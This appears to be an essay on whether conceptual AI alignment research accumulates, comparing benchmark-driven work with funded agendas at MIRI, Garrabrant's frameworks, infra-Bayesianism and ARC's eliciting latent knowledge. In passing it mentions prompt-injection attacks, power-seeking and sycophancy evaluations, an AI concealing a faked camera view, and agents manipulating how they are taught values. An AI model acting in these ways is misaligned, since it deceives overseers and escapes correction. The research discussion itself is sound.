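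In two further runs, a judge rejected any method it did not rate as surprising enough. The winning methods became much more novel, partly because the judge had filtered out the rest, and their benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. This is a little evidence that a gatekeeper can get more novelty by demanding it, without losing quality, at least when a benchmark is used to screen out the novel ideas that don't work. But forums that reward new frameworks have no such benchmark, so the result may not apply to them.

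Researchers can also improve a benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem. One team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over the model. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other tests of the same fault it closed 2% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Researchers can therefore build on earlier results for months and make progress only on the benchmark. The fixes for emergent misalignment that passed the standard questions failed in much the same way.

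Existing benchmarks could measure all ten faults, so the study has no ill-posed problem for comparison. Somebody could give the same agents the same forum and ask them for a better definition of corrigibility, with votes from the other agents in place of a score. If each agent then proposed its own definition and ignored the rest, career incentives couldn't be the reason, although the agents might be copying how people write on forums.

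### Were the rewards the same?

The main objection to these comparisons is that checkable work also pays better. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models by their makers, and that most of the industry funds it. Learning to diagnose a fine-tuned model probably prepares someone for such a job better than repairing a theorem about shutdown buttons does. An extension may also end up in a product. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic already uses one of the three fixes to train its models, and they designed some of their experiments to resemble that training.

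In the earlier numerical model, both *p*, the chance that an extension works, and s_E, the reward for producing it, are therefore higher for emergent misalignment than for corrigibility. Either difference could account for the extra extensions. The evidence counts against the simple incentive explanation that forums and funders reward novelty so strongly that alignment researchers won't extend anything. Conceptual researchers might still extend each other's work if they got more credit for it.

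The two communities also overlap less than one would like. Some of the work on emergent misalignment comes from organisations close to the forums, such as Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but other papers come from ETH Zürich, the University of Chicago and Lahore University of Management Sciences, whose researchers may care much more about publications than karma. They could presumably have published on corrigibility too, but referees can more easily judge a paper that replaces five attention heads and reports what happened. If that is why they chose the topic, the rewards were higher partly because the problem could be checked, as the combined view predicts.

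Being checkable in principle isn't enough for work on a problem to accumulate quickly, though. The 2015 shutdown problem could be checked on paper, but extensions came slowly. Debate might be a better test of whether precise theory accumulates without experiments, since Ngo credits it with substantive theoretical results, but someone would have to trace which of those results depend on earlier ones.

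How hard it is to start work on a problem may matter as much as how hard it is to check the results. Haseeb and Tahir needed a small open model, three public datasets and a few hundred training steps for each, and they didn't have to master a theory of agency first. Someone who wants to extend infra-Bayesianism has to learn a new version of probability theory before finding out whether they have anything to add.

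## What happened when conceptual agendas received sustained funding?

One of the five tests proposed earlier is what groups do when their funding continues. If incentives are the main reason frameworks multiply, we would expect funded groups to build on their own results. If the main reason is that the problem is immature, we would expect them to keep revising their foundations or give up.

MIRI has the longest record of sustained funding for conceptual work. Three other cases are useful comparisons: the frameworks the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed while MIRI employed him; Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism; and the work on eliciting latent knowledge at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded.

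### Four grants to MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI about $14.6 million.

| Year | Sum | Period | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | An unusual approach that might pay off, despite doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
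| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same committee's judgement |

Before the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy asked four advisers and eight academics to review recent results MIRI had put forward. Most thought the work competent but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities, which presumably made it harder for others to take up its results.

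Still, four of the five results addressed the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody can yet settle. MIRI was already building up a body of work on that question before the large grants arrived, and it thought the latest result, logical induction, was its best.

The paper "Logical Induction" treats probabilities as the market prices of contracts that each pay $1 if a mathematical claim turns out to be true. The prices are good if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, for example, the price of a contract that pays if a particular distant digit is 7 should settle near 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit. Outsiders had at least noticed the paper by 2016, when MIRI pointed to discussions of it on two mathematics blogs.

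A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers rated highly then reviewed logical induction very favourably. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives this review as a main reason for renewing Open Philanthropy's grant early and raising it to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. One reviewer's opinion could therefore have a large effect on funding, as one might expect in a field whose reviewers share few standards.

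Open Philanthropy let a committee set the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI and said that its view of the pros and cons had barely changed. It said much the same in 2020. After the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. In explaining these renewals, Open Philanthropy didn't mention anyone outside MIRI building on its results. MIRI's funding seems not to have depended on extensions of its work or on new frameworks, which makes it about as close to a test of secure funding as conceptual alignment work has come.

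### Deconfusion

In 2017 MIRI began several new research directions alongside agent foundations. Soares, its director at the time, wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI had enough money to pursue new approaches as well as the old ones. More money therefore led partly to new foundations, which counts against the idea that researchers start afresh mainly because they can't afford to continue.

Soares called the aim of both the old and the new work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were about as confused. A student today can avoid this confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought people were similarly confused about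 what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. He wrote that MIRI didn't yet know how to name the alignment problem precisely.

MIRI came close to admitting that the problem isn't well-posed, after studying it for years with little pressure to please forum voters. This is some of the best testimony for the preparadigmatic explanation, though MIRI also had an interest in describing the problem as one that needed its kind of research.

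The most ambitious new direction was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted foundations that would make an AI system's reasoning transparent from the start. Soares described the new work as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, though it might look like a new framework to an outsider. He said that while doing it he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, which is how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, given the limits on what a formal system can prove about itself.

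Solving the problem would count as an extension by any reasonable definition. But Soares said the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he wasn't spending much time writing papers. His salary freed him from having to publish, which helped him do research but didn't help others build on it.

MIRI also kept most of the new work private by default because it feared that its insights might help people build dangerous systems. This fits badly with Soares's argument that fields start to advance quickly once researchers can convey their ideas to each other accurately. Michael Faraday, for example, understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations. Where outsiders had nothing to read, their failure to extend the work is not evidence about forum incentives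 or the framework's quality.

### Why MIRI stopped

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted him as saying it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

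The people who knew the work best had misjudged its prospects, and afterwards couldn't say what had gone wrong. Soares had warned in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. MIRI's own staff seem to have had much the same difficulty, which better rewards for extending existing frameworks wouldn't have solved.

A detailed account of the failure could have been useful follow-up work. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, several people asked researchers to write up their failed attempts. One recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted a lot of effort repeating studies that others had tried but never reported. Because MIRI's work was mostly private, other researchers mainly learned that two well-known people had lost hope in it.

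Soares gave lack of time as one reason for stopping. He thought alignment researchers faced a deadline, so a group that was moving too slowly should drop its project and look for one with a real chance of finishing. Such a deadline is a separate cause from incentives and immaturity. Suppose extending a framework has a 50% chance of success within ten years but only a 10% chance within three. A researcher who expects to have three years is then in the same position as the pessimist in the earlier model, even if the framework is sound. New frameworks take time too, so a deadline favours starting again only if the old approach looks almost certain to finish too late.

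In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. It judged that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". It had kept its agent foundations team the same size without trying to expand it. According to MIRI's newsletter, Garrabrant and the rest of the team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that much of his research time that year had gone to the discussions that led to the decision, and then to applying for grants and jobs.

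MIRI revised its foundations and then largely gave up, which is mostly what the preparadigmatic explanation predicted for an agenda with continuation funding. The decade also gives the incentive explanation some support, because the group built on its own results while the funding lasted.

### Prior research and MIRI's habits

Another reason for the limited accumulation may be that MIRI engaged too little with prior research. A commenter whom MIRI had once supported made this criticism in response to Wentworth's essay, blaming hubris and calling MIRI something of an echo chamber. The commenter still credited MIRI with important progress in agent foundations, and thought that when it in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

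If the criticism is fair, secure funding may even have made the habit easier to keep, because a group that doesn't need referees or a stream of small grants has few people who can insist that it relate its work to the literature. But MIRI also had a principled reason to ignore much of the field. In 2020 its research leaders were pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from others, and said their next research directions probably wouldn't resemble the popular ones.

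Individual researchers at MIRI worked in quite different ways. In 2020 Evan Hubinger wrote an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, combined amplification with debate, and used complexity theory to compare alignment proposals. Amplification and debate both came from outside MIRI, so he was extending other groups' work. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* explained what he saw as the wider importance of logical induction. Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate based at Oxford, worked with three DeepMind researchers on how an agent can manipulate the process meant to teach it what to value.

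MIRI thus supported both people who extended frameworks and people who created them. Their topics and temperaments differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that neither MIRI's funding nor the general state of the field determined what each person did.

MIRI's praise was less evenly spread. It named two new frameworks, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work of 2020, while most of the extensions appeared further down, in individual researchers' lists of highlights. MIRI explained that research often stalls because people are looking at a problem the wrong way or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. That is a sincere reason to value new frameworks, but employees with secure salaries could still see which kind of work MIRI admired most.

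### Garrabrant's frameworks

Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. In the standard model, an agent receives inputs and sends outputs through a stable channel. A Cartesian frame is more like a table in which each row is something the agent could choose, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the outcome of that combination. One table might treat an office worker as the agent, while another treats the whole company as the agent and the worker as one of its parts.

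Garrabrant followed this in 2021 with finite factored sets, which MIRI called one of its largest results to date. Two coin tosses, for example, have four possible outcomes. You can identify an outcome by giving the result of each coin, or by giving the first coin's result and saying whether the two coins match. Either pair of facts picks out exactly one outcome, so both are factorisations of the same set.

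The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors needed to work out its value. If the factors are the two coins, the history of the first coin contains only that coin, while the history of "the coins match" contains both. Garrabrant defines one variable as coming before another in time if its history is part of the other's, so the first coin comes before the match. If the factors are instead the first coin and "the coins match", the second coin comes after the match. Two variables are orthogonal, a structural kind of independence, if their histories share no factors.

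Garrabrant's finite factored sets used new definitions to return to an old question. One aim of his earlier work on Cartesian frames had been to find a notion of sequence in time that would still hold under approximation. After finite factored sets, he moved on to geometric rationality, which studies agents that maximise a geometric average instead of an ordinary one.

A new name can make a research agenda seem to have changed more than it has. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) sets out Garrabrant's division of MIRI's alignment research into five areas. By November of that year he had renamed one from "naturalized world-models" to "embedded world-models", but logical uncertainty was still among its main examples.

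People took up finite factored sets to some extent. Daniel Filan, of the University of California, Berkeley, published examples of conditional orthogonality. Garrabrant, who invented the framework, later developed a successor, factored space models, with several co-authors.

Garrabrant had a stable salary while he developed all three frameworks, so the need for another short grant can't explain why he kept inventing them. He may have thought each new formalism would do more good than another theorem about the last one. He may also have enjoyed the work or valued the recognition. If he is unusually good at inventing formalisms, the field might even benefit most if he keeps doing it, as long as enough other people extend the results.

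### Infra-Bayesianism and its few users

Kosoy's agenda shows more continuity. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose one action yields 10 under one distribution and 0 under another, while a second action yields 6 and 5. A Bayesian who gives the first distribution a 70% chance prefers the first action, because its expected value is 7 and the second's is 5.7. An infra-Bayesian who can't justify the 70% prefers the second action, because its worst result is 5 instead of 0.

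In 2020 MIRI credited infra-Bayesianism to Kosoy and Alex Appel and thought it might apply to many problems, including decision theory and agents that are part of the world they reason about. That year they also published a revised version of Kosoy's work on approximation algorithms, which began as a 2015 draft. Working on one result for five years is the kind of persistence that critics of alignment frameworks say they want.

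By 2025 the agenda had grown into an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents, both human and AI, that would specify what it means for two agents to be aligned. Arb Research's review of that year lists three people working on it, including Kosoy. The list may be incomplete, but three is few for a framework that MIRI had singled out five years earlier.

So a few people have kept extending a framework while the wider field had no paradigm, as Kuhn would expect within a school. The lack of outside interest is harder to interpret, because it could come from doubts about the theory's relevance or from the effort of learning its mathematics. An agenda this small is also fragile, as phage research was when Burnet and Schlesinger were its main researchers.

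### A problem that spread further than its solutions

ARC's first major contribution was to pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond. The camera shows the diamond in place, but a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens, and the AI may know this. The difficulty is training the AI to report what it knows instead of what a person watching the camera would believe.

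In 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposed solutions. Unlike a salary, a prize pays for a proposal that a judge can assess on its own, so entrants gain little by repairing someone else's. But all entrants have to accept the same statement of the problem, and those who fail still learn a question that other people care about.

Research on ARC's problem continued after the prize ended. The 2025 review by Arb Research describes a line of research on finding what a model really believes when its output is false, and lists ten names, including Christiano's. The review also calls one approach to building AI systems with formal guarantees notable for not requiring a solution to ARC's problem. Researchers elsewhere evidently use the problem as a reference point, even when they are working on something else.

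The difference between ten names and three is weak evidence, because much of the work on latent knowledge involves experiments on existing models, which are easier to publish and more useful for getting a job. Still, the pattern resembles what happened with corrigibility, where the five conditions spread more widely than any proposal for meeting them. Researchers can work on another group's problem without accepting its whole account of what an agent is.

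People also disagree about whether to persist with ARC's problem. Wentworth imagined a newcomer who rightly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves. A commenter replied that no theoretical argument had ruled out a patchwork of partial solutions, and that people often stop at the first apparent hurdle. If the commenter is right, some researchers are leaving sound problems because they are too pessimistic, and others could persuade them to return by showing partial success.

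ARC went on to study heuristic arguments, which are explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does that fall short of full proofs. One intended use is detecting anomalies. If researchers had an explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond, they might notice when the same picture had a different cause.

Another use of heuristic explanations is to estimate the chance of rare behaviour. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million. Somebody who tests it on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and estimating the risk as zero. They would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A heuristic explanation would instead estimate the probability from the network's structure.

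According to Arb Research, ARC's goal by 2025 was a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. It is much easier to check whether a method meets that goal than whether an AI has reported everything it knows. ARC's researchers used their time partly to find a better-posed problem, as one would hope securely funded researchers in an immature field would do. The new problem could also let outsiders contribute, because they could compare a proposed method with sampling without agreeing on what knowledge is.

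### Accumulation within groups and between them

Suppose five groups each produce six results, and each result after a group's first builds on that group's previous one. Then 25 of the 30 results extend an earlier one, an extension rate of 83%, even though no group has used another group's work.

Funding a group mostly encourages chains of this sort. Open Philanthropy's grants paid MIRI's staff to continue, but gave academics elsewhere no new reason to learn logical induction. In the earlier model, the grants raised the reward for extension only inside MIRI. The incentive explanation is therefore consistent with outsiders ignoring well-funded frameworks.

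One junior researcher's account offers slight evidence that it would help to fund outsiders to work on another group's framework. The researcher, who discussed Wentworth's essay, had stopped rushing out papers and said they would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. They advised people with stable funding, such as PhD students, to spend more time learning first. Outsiders need to do that learning before they can extend a framework. A funder could test whether this funding helps by offering two-year grants to people who would work on a framework they hadn't invented.

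Some people in the field preferred to postpone this kind of accumulation. A LessWrong participant explaining MIRI's outlook wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever had done best. That could work if researchers can recognise the best approach, but MIRI's experience with its own private research suggests they might find this difficult.

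It isn't always good for a group to keep extending its own work, either. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by sticking with doomed or irrelevant problems as by choosing easy ones, and suggested that they had spent too much time on decision theory. On this view, some of the work MIRI steadily built up was a mistake, and MIRI was right to stop.

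### Fewer than four independent tests

MIRI employed Garrabrant, supported some of Kosoy's work and publicised both frameworks, so the four cases are closer to two independent ones. All four are also well known partly because they lasted, and conceptual researchers who had a few years of funding and produced nothing memorable don't appear here.

MIRI also produced its good result, logical induction, before its first large grant, which followed a review of that work. Nobody knows what the same people would have done on six-month grants. They might have written fewer extensions, or the need to convince strangers might have pushed them to publish the extensions they had.

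A salary also doesn't remove the wish for recognition, and some people simply enjoy the work. One early contributor to agent foundations, whose idea was the basis for the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, described the subject as an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Secure funding may just make it easier for people who prefer inventing concepts over repairing them to keep inventing.
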